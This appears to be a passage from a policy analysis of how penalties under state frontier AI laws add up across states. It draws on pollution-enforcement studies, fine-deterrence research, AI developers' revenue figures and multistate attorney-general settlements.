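Some states may not even charge for their own share. Economists describe deterrence as a public good because once other states' penalties have led a developer to run its tests, everyone is safer, including the residents of states that did nothing. When contributions to a public good are voluntary, each contributor weighs only its own costs and benefits.

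A state spends very little to write a penalty into a statute and much more to investigate a developer, so I expect states to free-ride mainly by investigating less, which lowers the probability of punishment.

If a $3 million investigation would prevent $20 million in expected harm, it is worth its cost to the country as a whole. But a state whose residents bear a tenth of that harm would spend $3 million to save them $2 million.

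States may hold back even when an investigation is worth its cost to each of them. Suppose an investigation costs a quarter of what each state's residents gain from it, and one is enough for everybody. A state with sole responsibility would always investigate, but if several states share responsibility and can't coordinate, each would prefer that another did it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If n states all follow the same strategy, the probability that at least one investigates is 1 − (c/v)^(n/(n−1)), where c is the cost and v is the benefit to each state. With c/v at one quarter, this is 94% for two states, 88% for three and 79% for ten.

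In the volunteer's dilemma, adding enforcers makes it less likely that at least one will act. The formula for independent enforcers predicts the opposite because it holds p, each state's chance of acting, fixed, when in the dilemma that chance falls as more states join. Attorneys general do talk to one another, so these figures probably overstate the problem.

### Evidence from pollution enforcement

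There is no record of states free-riding on frontier AI penalties, since only California can impose them so far. Environmental law offers a long record, because US states enforce many federal pollution rules and pollution often crosses their borders.

Hutchinson and Kennedy (2013), in *Transboundary pollution and the selective enforcement of environmental policy*, modeled identical states that enforce a federal emissions standard while wind carries some pollution into the next state. Each state in the model weighs the damage inside its borders against its own factories' compliance costs. It therefore sets lower effective penalties for factories near the downwind border, and those factories put less effort into complying.

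Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies*, tested for free-riding under the Clean Water Act. The Environmental Protection Agency lets states take over permits and enforcement under the Act, and they did so in different years. Sigman used data from 501 river monitoring stations from 1973 to 1995 and scored water quality with an index of five common pollutants. She compared each station with itself over time, which ruled out explanations based on lasting differences between places.

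Water quality was 4% lower at stations downstream of a state that ran its own program. Sigman put the environmental cost to downstream households at $17 million in 1983, compared with an estimated $11 billion in yearly benefits from the Act as a whole. The $17 million excludes any extra cleanup spending by downstream states.

The 4% result is fairly fragile. When Sigman used pollution averages for the whole year instead of just the summer, it fell to 2% and was no longer statistically significant. She also warned against concluding that the federal government should take over, because federal standards were already in place and hadn't prevented free-riding, and local control might have benefits worth more than $17 million.

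Sigman measured water quality rather than enforcement, and studies of enforcement disagree. *Environmental Free Riding in State Water Pollution Enforcement* (Konisky and Woods, 2012) used precise facility locations to examine how states enforced the Clean Water Act against major polluters. The results were mixed but generally did not support the free-riding theory.

In *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation*, Grant and Langpap (2026) found that between 1999 and 2019, states took 37% to 39% fewer formal enforcement actions under the same law against major facilities within 50 miles of where a stream leaves the state. (The paper's conclusion gives the gap as roughly 30%.) Dissolved oxygen, a measure of a river's health, was 3% to 4% lower near these exits, a loss Grant and Langpap valued at $372 million to $476 million.

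One possible reason for the disagreement is that Grant and Langpap separated out the effect of local environmental groups, which press regulators to act near borders. A study that didn't do this could find a smaller gap because the groups had already narrowed it.

Official records may also miss much of what regulators do. Hutchinson and Kennedy cite research finding that about 90% of administrative enforcement actions are unofficial, such as a phone call or an oral warning. They therefore studied compliance, at over 42,000 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act from 1999 to 2008. About 60% of the facilities with a serious violation were in counties on a state border, compared with 56% of those without one. Facilities closer to a border were still more likely to violate after they controlled for other differences.

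Taken together, the studies indicate that some free-riding is likely, but not how much. They apply only partly to AI, because a state downstream of a polluting factory usually depends on the upstream state to police it, whereas any state with a frontier AI law can penalize a developer that operates there. This should make it harder for a developer's home state to shift harm onto other states by being lenient.

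States are still tempted to wait for another state to act. In a study of rivers, Meng found that states were 26% to 56% less likely to write a federal cleanup plan for rivers within 10 kilometers downstream of a border, where the state upstream might do the cleaning instead. They were only 10% to 19% less likely to write one just upstream of a border, where the pollution would soon flow into another state.

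### Why a state may charge too much

States that collect penalties also have a reason to set them too high. A state keeps the penalty it collects, but if the penalty makes the developer cut back on other activities, people everywhere may lose the benefits. State and federal enforcers together collect billions of dollars a year from settlements and court judgments (Lemos and Minzner 2014, *For-Profit Public Enforcement*).

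Economists use the term common agency for situations like this, in which several parties each try to influence one company without coordinating. In a simple example, the rules are so vague that every model release leads to a fine. A developer would release ten models a year without fines, and it releases one fewer for each $1 million in expected fines per model.

A single state maximizing its revenue would charge $5 million per model. The developer would release five models, and the state would collect $25 million. Ten states acting separately would each charge only about $0.9 million, but the total would be $9.1 million per model. The developer would then release roughly one model a year, and the ten states together would collect about $8 million. The combined charge is higher because each state ignores the revenue the other nine lose when its own charge leads the developer to release fewer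 models.

This example treats a penalty as a toll on releasing models, but the current AI laws charge a compliant developer nothing. Overcharging is therefore a danger mainly where duties are unclear or courts make mistakes. A state's desire for revenue also doesn't guarantee deterrence, because a penalty that stops every violation raises no money. A state that cared only about revenue would prefer a penalty that developers keep paying.

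The current maximums give little sign of overcharging. They point toward states charging too little, whatever the reason.

### Is overlapping enforcement worth having?

Legal scholars were debating overlapping enforcement long before states regulated AI, and much of the case against it concerns the combined burden on the violator. Bierschbach and Stein (2005) say in *Overenforcement* that overenforcement occurs when a violator's total losses, in and out of court, exceed the best amount for deterrence. On this view, a legislature should count other states' penalties as well as the customers and reputation that a developer would lose after a violation.

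Bierschbach and Stein suggest that when lawmakers can't easily adjust the penalty itself, the legal system can make liability harder to establish, for example through rules of evidence. This seems a poor fit for the AI laws because courts can already impose less than the maximum, and a higher standard of proof would make hard-to-detect violations even harder to punish.

*Enforcement Gone Amok* (2020), from the Institute for Legal Reform, a business lobby, objects to several regulators pursuing the same wrongdoing and to agencies using vague laws to pressure companies into settling. The lobby has an obvious interest in lighter enforcement, but its concern about vague laws has some merit. The formula for independent enforcers also applies to mistakes. If each state has a 10% chance of wrongly penalizing a compliant developer, and their mistakes are independent, the developer has a 27% chance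 of at least one wrongful penalty with three states and a 65% chance with ten.

Private investors and a federal agency can both sue over securities fraud. Supporters call the private lawsuits a "necessary supplement" to the agency's work, but Rose, in *Reforming Securities Litigation Reform*, finds that rationale underdeveloped and asks whether public enforcement alone might be better. A legislature could likewise ask what a second or tenth state would catch that the first one misses.

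Clopton argues that the case for multiple enforcers depends on what is going wrong with enforcement. If enforcers are missing good cases, giving more of them authority can bring in resources and information, though letting them all file duplicate suits may undo some of the benefit. If one enforcer settles for too little, a second should still be free to sue, with the payments offset so that the company doesn't pay twice for the same thing. New York, for example, could still sue a developer that had reached a lenient settlement with California.

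The antitrust scholar Bartholomew goes further. According to The Regulatory Review's *Harmonizing Antitrust Enforcement* (2024), Bartholomew thinks that overlapping enforcement makes up for limited resources and corrects errors. Bartholomew also thinks that fears of overenforcement are misplaced because enforcers can't duplicate one another's relief. That reason doesn't apply to civil penalties, since three states can each collect $1 million for the same broken commitment. A penalty shared among states works only if each state collects its part.

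Clopton and Bartholomew defend overlap as a way to catch more violations, assuming the company won't pay several times over. By contrast, a legislature that sets a shared penalty needs the payments to accumulate. It therefore can't rely on the usual defense of redundancy and has to show that the total is about right.

Someone would have to manage the total penalty across states. Rosenberg and Sullivan (2018), writing about antitrust, argue that public and private enforcers can reach the best joint level of enforcement only with a mechanism that coordinates their investments, lawsuits and settlements. They propose giving all enforcement rights to the public enforcer, which would then auction off the right to bring a class action. The states have no such mechanism because no attorney general can decide how large a penalty another state may impose.

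## Whether companies treat fines as a cost of doing business

The calculations so far assume that a developer weighs its expected penalty against its gain from a violation. Skeptics of fines often say that companies treat them as a cost of doing business, which can mean two things. The fine may be smaller than the gain, so that breaking the law and paying is cheaper than complying. Or people may come to see the fine as a price, so that they feel free to pay it instead of doing what they used to feel obliged to do.

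The remedy depends on why fines fail to deter. If they are just too small, fines from more states will bring the total closer to what a developer gains by breaking the law. But if a small fine weakens developers' sense of duty, a state that enacts one and waits for others to add theirs could make developers less careful in the meantime than they were with no fine.

### The day-care experiment

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay when parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centers began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when parents came at least ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing.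 At the start of week 17, the six centers dropped the fine without explanation.

| Average late pickups per center each week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled at the centers that introduced a fine and stayed high after the fine was removed. The fine's small size can't explain this, because even a small fine made being late slightly more expensive, so lateness should have stayed the same or fallen a little.

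Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine gave parents information. The contract set a closing time but didn't say what would happen to parents who missed it, so they might have feared something drastic, such as the center excluding their child. Once the center announced a 10-shekel fine, parents had reason to believe nothing worse would follow, and they still believed it after the fine ended. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) describe a more familiar explanation, that the fine made the extra care feel like a service for sale and crowded out parents' own motives for coming on time.

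The fine was also low compared with a babysitter's pay of 15 to 20 shekels an hour or the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect, and they suggest that a very large one would have stopped lateness. When a French city fined late parents, delays did not rise as they had in Haifa. The French fine increased with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort.

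The experiment is weak evidence of how AI developers would behave. The offense was trivial, the centers always noticed it, and the parents made the decision themselves. In a large company, lawyers and managers who are used to weighing costs help decide when to release a model, so there may be less guilt for a fine to replace.

The information explanation applies to companies more easily. Before 2026, a developer that broke a published safety promise couldn't be sure how the government would react. A $1 million maximum fine might lead developers to expect a mild reaction, but their lawyers would know that victims can still sue and other regulators can still investigate. The experiment gives legislatures a reason to avoid token fines, but it doesn't show that current fines will make developers less careful.

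### Evidence that fines work

Studies of companies often find that fines reduce violations. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) followed 217 large US pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report every month how much they discharged of two common water pollutants, so the researchers could see violations that never led to a penalty.

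One additional fine on a mill cut the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the one that was fined. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had much less effect than an extra fine.

These results suggest that mills were unsure whether their regulator would punish violations and learned from a neighbor's fine that it would. However, in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Shimshack (2007) reports that the reduction shrank to about 27% in the second year. Violations were also uncommon, with about 2% of mills breaking their limits in an average month, so a two-thirds cut was a fall of less than two percentage points.

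Mills might have responded to a fine by hiding their pollution instead of reducing it. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported differently when an inspector was present, and found no sign that they did.

If AI developers respond like the mills, California could deter several of them by penalizing one. But the fine would deter the others by making punishment seem more likely, and the statutory maximum limits how much that can achieve. In the running example, if one fine convinced the developer that all three states were certain to fine it $1 million each, its expected penalty would rise from $1.5 million to $3 million, still far less than the $10 million it saves by skipping the test. The mill study measured only how mills responded to their own regulator, so it doesn't show that a fine in California would make developers expect one in New York.

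A regulator can get more deterrence from the same fines by reserving the heaviest ones for repeat violators. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies this approach under the Clean Air Act, where regulators inspect "high priority violators" more often and fine them more. Their 2019 draft gives the example of a Texas oil refinery that entered this category in 2011 after a closed valve caused a leak. When it had another minor release in 2012, it paid double the usual fine. It left the category in 2013, after investing in better pollution controls.

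The researchers built a model of when a plant invests in pollution controls and fitted it to more than 2.5 million quarterly observations. They then simulated enforcement without escalation. Pollution damage rose by 164% when total fines were held constant. Holding damage constant instead required 519% more in fines. These results depend on the model correctly predicting what plants would do under rules they never faced.

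Escalating fines work because a plant can avoid the highest ones by fixing its problems. New York and Illinois use a simple version of this by setting a higher maximum for later violations, but it will deter less if each state counts only violations of its own law.

Publicity can also make a penalty more effective. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about some violators. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the agency's cutoff for issuing a release to separate the effect of publicity from other differences between workplaces. After a press release about one facility, other facilities broke fewer safety rules and had fewer injuries. The agency would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single release did.

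Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from their workers. According to the American Economic Association's account of the study, weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may reduce the effect. Frontier developers depend on researchers who can easily find work elsewhere, so they may care a lot about how their staff would react. But the press already covers these developers closely, so their employees might learn little from a state's announcement.

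Publicity probably doesn't add up the way money does, which is a drawback for a legislature considering a shared penalty. Three states can collect three fines for the same skipped test, but the second and third announcements will repeat much of the first.

### Evidence that fines often fail

The strongest evidence against relying on higher fines comes from hazardous waste regulation. Arfmann (1991) reports in *The Double Jeopardy Problem Inherent in RCRA Enforcement* that the EPA revised its penalty policy in October 1990 after critics complained that its fines didn't offset what companies gained by breaking the law. The economist Sarah Stafford later examined 8,411 facilities before and after a rule change that made potential fines 10 to 20 times higher. According to Shimshack's review, the probability of a violation fell by only about 15%.

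If every doubling of the fine had the same proportional effect, each would have cut violations by just 4% or 5%. Ten states with equal fines can impose ten times as much as one state, so if AI developers responded like these facilities, adding nine states would not reduce violations much.

One possible explanation is that the new fines were still too small. If the expected fine rises from 1% of the gain to 20%, breaking the law remains profitable. Some violations may also have been mistakes, which fines do less to prevent. Another Stafford study, cited in Shimshack's review, found that facilities facing more complex rules were more likely to violate them.

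Another difference is that Stafford looked at higher potential fines and had no data on how often regulators imposed them, whereas Shimshack and Ward's mill study looked at fines that companies actually paid. Raising the maximum fine may have little effect until a regulator uses the higher limit. *Certainty of Punishment* reports that some empirical studies find that raising the probability of punishment matters more than raising its severity, while experiments have found the opposite.

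A company that breaks the law again after paying a fine might have broken it more often without the fine, so repeat offenses alone don't show that fines fail. There is little research comparing what companies did after a fine with what they would have done without one. Shimshack's review describes one study of US companies from 1970 to 1997, which found that civil penalties and the smaller penalties that agencies impose themselves reduced repeat offenses by about the same amount. Criminal sanctions appeared to work better. Shimshack calls these results extremely preliminary and notes that some repeat offenders may have unusually high compliance costs.

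Facebook, a prominent repeat offender, agreed in July 2019 to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion for violating a 2012 order about deceptive privacy claims. The penalty was about 9% of its 2018 revenue and 5,000 times the current maximum in California. Yet when newspapers reported on July 12 that the FTC had approved the settlement, Facebook's shares rose by almost 2%, adding about $10 billion to its market value. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the settlement, argued that the penalty was small given what Facebook had gained.

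The rise in the share price is weaker evidence than it seems. Facebook had warned investors in April that it might pay $3 billion to $5 billion, so by July the price already reflected much of the cost. The settlement also removed uncertainty about what else the FTC might demand. The market's response shows that investors had feared something at least as bad, but determining whether Facebook profited from the violation would require an estimate of what its privacy practices had earned.

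### What a company loses besides the fine

A small fine might be enough if a company that breaks the law also loses customers or investors. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The reputational loss, meaning the fall in expected future cash flows due to lower sales and higher contracting and financing costs, was more than 7.5 times as large.

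Polluters fare better. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly examined 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000. Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* explains that they measured how share prices moved over the two days around the first press report, then compared the losses with the fines in the 148 cases where they could find one. Share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties alone would explain, so there was little sign of a separate reputational loss.

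John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied companies that British financial regulators had penalized. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), they report that reputational losses averaged almost nine times the fines, but only companies that had wronged their own customers or investors suffered these losses. When the victims were third parties, share prices tended to rise slightly, if they moved at all.

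This makes sense if reputation mainly reflects whether people want to keep dealing with a company. An investor who has read false accounts has reason to distrust the next set, but a factory's customers may never meet the people who live downstream from it, so they may have less reason to stop buying.

Much of the harm that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent would fall on third parties. If a developer skips a test and someone uses its model to attack a water system, most of the victims won't be its customers. The research on pollution suggests that the developer's market losses would mainly reflect its expected legal costs. A false statement about a model's risks looks more like financial misreporting, at least if customers or investors relied on it. Customers would also have a direct reason to leave if a model escaped control and damaged their systems.

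AI developers may be more exposed than the average polluter because some depend heavily on new investment. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a safety scandal lowered that valuation by 0.1%, OpenAI's owners would lose $1.25 billion, over a thousand times California's maximum penalty.

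Even so, a legislature shouldn't count on that loss. Investors might care little about a danger to strangers, and might even welcome an earlier release. A large reputational loss also gives a developer more reason to hide a violation. If reporting an incident would cost the developer's owners $1.25 billion, an extra penalty of $1 million or $3 million for failing to report it gives the developer little more reason to report it.

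### The fines in minutes of revenue

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic told investors that its own was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Both companies were growing quickly, so annualized revenue, which projects the latest sales over a full year, gives a more current picture. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of September, according to 凤凰网, and Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). The companies' figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

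The table shows how long each company would take to earn an amount equal to the maximum penalties. The last column is for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in the laws.

| Penalty | OpenAI | Anthropic | Developer at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million: one state, first violation | 11 minutes | 6 minutes | 18 hours |
| $3 million: all three states, first violation | 32 minutes | 19 minutes | 2 days |
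| $7 million: all three states, later violation | 74 minutes | 45 minutes | 5 days |

A penalty deters a developer if the expected penalty exceeds what the developer would save by breaking the rule, whatever the penalty's size relative to revenue. Suppose OpenAI could save $50,000 by publishing a document late, with a 0.5 probability of a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty would be $500,000, ten times the saving, so OpenAI would be deterred even though $1 million is only 11 minutes of its revenue. A developer near the threshold that could save $10 million by skipping a test would skip it, even though the same penalty would cost it most of a day's revenue.

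Revenue also includes income unrelated to the violation. If fines were set as a percentage of revenue, a developer with a large advertising business would pay far more than a specialist AI company for skipping the same test. Revenue doesn't show what a company can afford, either. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter, for example, was larger than its revenue.

The US Environmental Protection Agency already calculates air pollution fines from two main components, the gravity of the violation and the economic benefit to the plant, according to the 2019 draft by Blundell and colleagues. When a developer's gain is hard to measure, revenue can serve as a rough substitute, because a developer that sells more usually stands to earn more from releasing a model early.

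### What a week's earlier release is worth

The largest gain from skipping a safety test may be the time saved. No developer has published what a week saved is worth, but recent revenue growth allows a rough estimate. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October 2026, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026).

Suppose a new model raises a developer's annualized revenue by U, and the developer keeps a share m of the extra revenue after paying to serve customers. Releasing the model a week earlier adds a week of those sales before the next model replaces it, so the developer gains m × U/52. This is true even if customers switch gradually, as long as sales reach their full level before the next model arrives and the next model's release date doesn't change.

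The table is based on two guesses, that m is one half and that a new model accounts for some share of Anthropic's October growth. The last two columns show the penalty needed to cancel the gain if each state has a 0.5 probability of punishing the violation.

| Share of October growth due to the new model | Gain from one week | Penalty if one state acts alone | Penalty in each of three states |
|---|---|---|---|
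| 10% | $10 million | $19 million | $6 million |
| 25% | $24 million | $48 million | $16 million |
| 50% | $48 million | $96 million | $32 million |
| 100% | $96 million | $192 million | $64 million |

If a quarter of the growth came from the model, about 48 states would each need a $1 million penalty to cancel the gain from a one-week head start. The three existing laws, with an expected total penalty of $1.5 million for a first violation, would cancel the gain from about ten and a half hours. They would deter a one-week head start only if the model accounted for less than 2% of the growth.

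OpenAI's figures give a similar result. Its quarterly revenue rose from about $6.7 billion to $10 billion between the second and third quarters, an increase equivalent to about $13 billion a year. If new models accounted for a quarter of that increase and the company kept half of the extra sales, it would keep about $32 million a week.

The estimates could be too high. October may have been an unusually good month for Anthropic, which warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan notes. A shortage of computing power could also limit how much a new model adds to sales, since serving more customers with it might mean serving fewer with an older one. But the estimates could also be too low, because a developer that releases first may win customers who stay after its rivals catch up, and those sales would continue well beyond the extra week.

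The estimate applies only when a violation brings the release forward. If a developer can run a test alongside other release preparations, skipping it saves only staff time and computing costs. Filing an incident report late usually wouldn't bring a release forward, though hiding the incident might prevent a delay.

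## How multistate settlements turn many claims into one payment

The calculations so far add up penalties as if each state sued separately and collected its own. But when many attorneys general pursue a company over the same conduct, they usually negotiate a multistate settlement, a single agreement in which the company pays one sum, changes its conduct and resolves all their claims. A legislature that relies on other states' penalties needs to know whether that sum grows with each state that joins.

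### How a case proceeds

No law requires state attorneys general to act together. A multistate case is two or more states voluntarily acting together, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023*.

According to Troutman's *Navigating Multistate State AG Investigations* (2026), a guide by lawyers who defend companies, staff in different attorney general offices usually discuss possible problems on weekly calls until a run of complaints, a whistleblower or a news story prompts them to act. Sometimes one state investigates alone, finds a practice that affects consumers nationwide and invites others to join.

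The attorneys general may start by publicly sending a company a joint letter. According to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), Facebook dropped its plans for a children's version of Instagram after receiving one. Attorneys general have also written jointly to AI companies, including OpenAI. These letters impose no penalty, and many investigations start without a letter.

A few states then lead the case for the rest, often as an executive committee. The Tennessee Attorney General's *40 Attorneys General Announce Historic Google Settlement over Location Tracking* (2022) reports that Oregon and Nebraska led the negotiations with Google, eight states assisted them, and another thirty joined the final settlement.

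The states gather evidence with civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. They agree with the company on how to keep documents confidential, because some states' public-records laws protect investigative files much better than others do. Both sides then argue the legal claims in meetings and in writing before negotiating a payment and terms for the company's future conduct. Google, for example, agreed to pay $391.5 million and to give users clearer information about location tracking.

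The executive committee also proposes how to divide the money. At a conference panel that Mondaq summarized, attorneys general complained that these plans are sometimes unfair to other states in the group. Tennessee, which assisted in the Google case, received $14.6 million, or about $2.07 per resident. Georgia, which has over 50% more people but signed on only at the end, received $12.4 million, or about $1.14 per resident, according to the Georgia Attorney General's *Carr* (2022).

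Finally, each attorney general decides whether to sign. A state that signs releases the company from the claims the agreement covers and so can't sue over them later. Consumers usually keep their own claims.

### What a state gains by joining or staying out

A state that joins a multistate settlement gets money and conduct terms for little work. Sharing the cost can also make an investigation worthwhile when no state would pay for it alone. If three states split the cost of the $3 million investigation in the earlier example, each would pay $1 million to save its residents $2 million.

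In return, the state accepts the leaders' legal theory and their judgment of how much the company should pay, and it can't ask for more later if they settled for too little. But Cox, Widman and Totten (2018), in *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement*, point out that joining may require only a signature, while staying out may cost a state millions of dollars.

A state that stays out of a multistate case can still benefit from the group's work. South Carolina did not join two multistate cases against drug companies, but in 2014 it settled its own cases against the same companies on similar claims. One settlement, with Pfizer's subsidiary Wyeth, came less than three weeks after the last of 42 other states had completed theirs. South Carolina could use the legal theory the group had already developed without accepting the amount the group had settled for.

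Texas stayed out of the 1998 tobacco agreement. According to The Texas Lawbook, it had already settled with cigarette makers for $15.3 billion, and it received about $3 billion more after the other states reached their deal. That comes to roughly $900 per resident, about what the 46 states in the main agreement received on average, so Texas kept control of its case by acting alone but apparently didn't get much more money per resident.

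### Why the total is not the sum of the maximums

In the earlier example of ten states that each charge $20 million, the maximum penalties add up to $200 million, but the developer expects to lose only $100 million in court. If defending each case would cost it $2 million, it should be willing to pay up to $120 million to settle all ten cases. If suing would cost each state $1 million, the ten together should accept anything above $90 million. The two sides will probably settle between those figures, at about half the statutory total.

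Now suppose that only three of the ten states would go to court. The developer then expects to lose $30 million and spend $6 million on its defense, so it would pay up to $36 million to avoid those suits. It may pay something extra for the other seven signatures, since those states could change their minds, but it has no reason to pay ten full shares. A legislature that counts likely signatures will therefore overestimate how much the other states add to what the developer pays.

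Low maximum penalties weaken the threat of a lawsuit further. A state that spends $1 million on a lawsuit with a 50% chance of winning a $1 million penalty loses $500,000 on average. An attorney general might sue anyway, to enforce the law or change the company's conduct, but the developer has more reason to doubt that the state will sue.

Actual settlements vary enormously:

| Settlement | Participants | Money for the states | Average per participant |
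|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies, 1998 | 46 states | Over $200 billion | Over $4.3 billion |
| Three opioid distributors, 2021 | 46 states | Up to $21 billion | Up to $457 million |
| Equifax data breach, 2019 | 50 attorneys general | $175 million | $3.5 million |
| Google location tracking, 2022 | 40 states | $391.5 million | $9.8 million |

The averages hide large differences between states. The two biggest totals are also poor guides to a penalty for skipping a safety test. The states in the tobacco settlement also wanted to recover what they had spent on smokers' medical care through Medicaid, a public health insurance program. The opioid distributors will pay over 18 years, mainly to help states and local governments deal with addiction. In both cases vast harm had already happened, whereas the frontier AI laws punish failures that may have harmed nobody.

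The Equifax breach exposed the data of nearly 150 million people. Equifax paid the states a little over $1 for each person affected, in addition to a $425 million fund for consumers. If the states had collected $100 per person, they would have received almost $15 billion.

Delay also makes a settlement cheaper for the company. The attorneys general opened their investigation of Google after the Associated Press reported on its location tracking in 2018, and they settled in November 2022. If a company discounts future payments at 10% a year, a $10 million payment due in four years costs it about $6.8 million in today's money. A developer gains from an early release immediately, so a penalty that arrives years later has to be larger to deter that release.

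### Why Texas collected more than forty states

Texas's settlements are the strongest apparent evidence for acting alone, but they involved different conduct and a much stronger law. Texas collected $1.375 billion from Google in 2025, three and a half times what the 40 states had received together, and had settled with Meta, Facebook's parent company, for $1.4 billion a year earlier.

| | Forty states and Google | Texas and Google | Texas and Meta |
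|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2025 | 2024 |
| Payment | $391.5 million | $1.375 billion | $1.4 billion over five years |
| Payment per resident | About $1.70 | About $44 | About $45 |
| Conduct | Location tracking | Location tracking, private browsing, voiceprints and face scans | Face scans |
| Laws | General consumer-protection laws | Texas's consumer-protection and biometric laws | Texas's consumer-protection and biometric laws |

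The law firm Bracewell (2025) explains that Texas filed two lawsuits against Google in 2022. One used the state's general law against deceptive trade practices to challenge Google's location tracking and its data collection in Chrome's "Incognito" mode. The other accused Google of violating a separate Texas law on biometric data by collecting voiceprints and face scans. The 40-state settlement covered only location tracking, so Google's payment to Texas settled more claims.

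Texas's biometric law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*. If a court counted one violation per person, the maximum would be $25 billion for every million Texans affected. The Texas Attorney General said Meta's case involved "millions of Texans", so by that count its maximum would have been at least $50 billion. The $1.4 billion settlement was less than 3% of that.

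Google's location-tracking claims probably account for only a small part of its payment to Texas. *Texas Settles Google Privacy Suits For More Than $1.3 Billion* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that an appeals court had dismissed those claims, and that Texas had asked the state's supreme court to review the ruling when the parties settled. *Google to pay Texas $1.4B to end privacy cases* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Google had won lower-court rulings in both lawsuits that year. The biometric claims may still have worried Google, since even a small chance of losing could be expensive when the maximum penalty is tens of billions of dollars. Meta paid nearly the same amount in a case about face scans alone, which supports this explanation.

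California is a closer comparison with the 40 states. It stayed out of their settlement and settled its own location-tracking case in 2023 for $93 million, or about $2.40 per resident. That was the most any state except Texas had collected from Google for similar violations, according to the Texas Attorney General. California received about 40% more per resident than the group's average, a much smaller advantage than Texas's. One settlement can't show how much a state usually gains by acting alone, and California had to pay for its own case.

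Texas also spent heavily on litigation. Its case against Google lasted three years, and the state hired the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2025) to help. Two other firms worked on the Meta case. The settlement figures don't show how much Texas kept after paying its lawyers.

The Texas settlements are better evidence that a state should write a strong frontier AI law than that it should refuse to cooperate with other states. The biometric law had a high maximum penalty, and there were potentially millions of violations. The frontier AI laws have much lower maximums for large companies, and a skipped test might count as one violation however many people it endangered.

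Meta's settlement with Texas also shows that payments in different states can add up. In 2021, a judge approved a $650 million settlement of similar claims in a class action by Facebook users in Illinois (Lathan, 2024). That did not stop Texas from later collecting $1.4 billion for its own residents. A legislature can't assume that payments will add up this way when several states join one settlement, because the company then negotiates a single total.

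### How often states act together

Joint cases are rare but tend to involve the largest companies. Cox, Widman and Totten examined 798 consumer-protection cases that state and federal enforcers resolved in 2014. States acting alone brought 671 of them, and 23 involved enforcers from two or more jurisdictions. All 23 ended in settlements, and seven included at least 42 states.

Most defendants in the single-state cases were very small, with median annual revenue of $460,000 among businesses with available data. The median in the seven largest multistate cases was almost $3 billion. Frontier developers are closer in size to the latter defendants, so a multistate case is a plausible response if one of them deceives consumers nationwide.

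The amounts that governments kept, excluding compensation for consumers, also differed greatly:

| Type of case | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| One state | $340,000 | $12,000 |
| Small group, up to 20 states | $640,000 | $580,000 |
| Large group, at least 42 states | $102.5 million | $30 million |

Split among 42 states, the $30 million median comes to about $700,000 each, less than California's maximum penalty for one violation. The Google settlement's average of $9.8 million per state was therefore unusually high. The large-group figures come from just seven cases, and two national mortgage settlements account for most of the money that all enforcers obtained that year.

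A small number of states do much of the organizing. Nine states with many cases and large recoveries, including New York, held 48% of the leadership roles in group cases. Another nine made little or no use of their general consumer-protection laws on their own. California, which has the country's largest attorney general's office, resolved only two cases by itself but helped lead three group cases. One year of data can't show whether that was typical. Still, a legislature should ask both how many states could join a case and whether the usual leaders will take an interest in AI.

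Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University, has compiled a longer record. His database covers settlements since the early 1980s and lists their leaders, participants and amounts, according to NAAG's *About Multistate Litigation and Settlements*. NAAG reported in 2021 that states had recently been reaching 25 to 35 multistate settlements a year.

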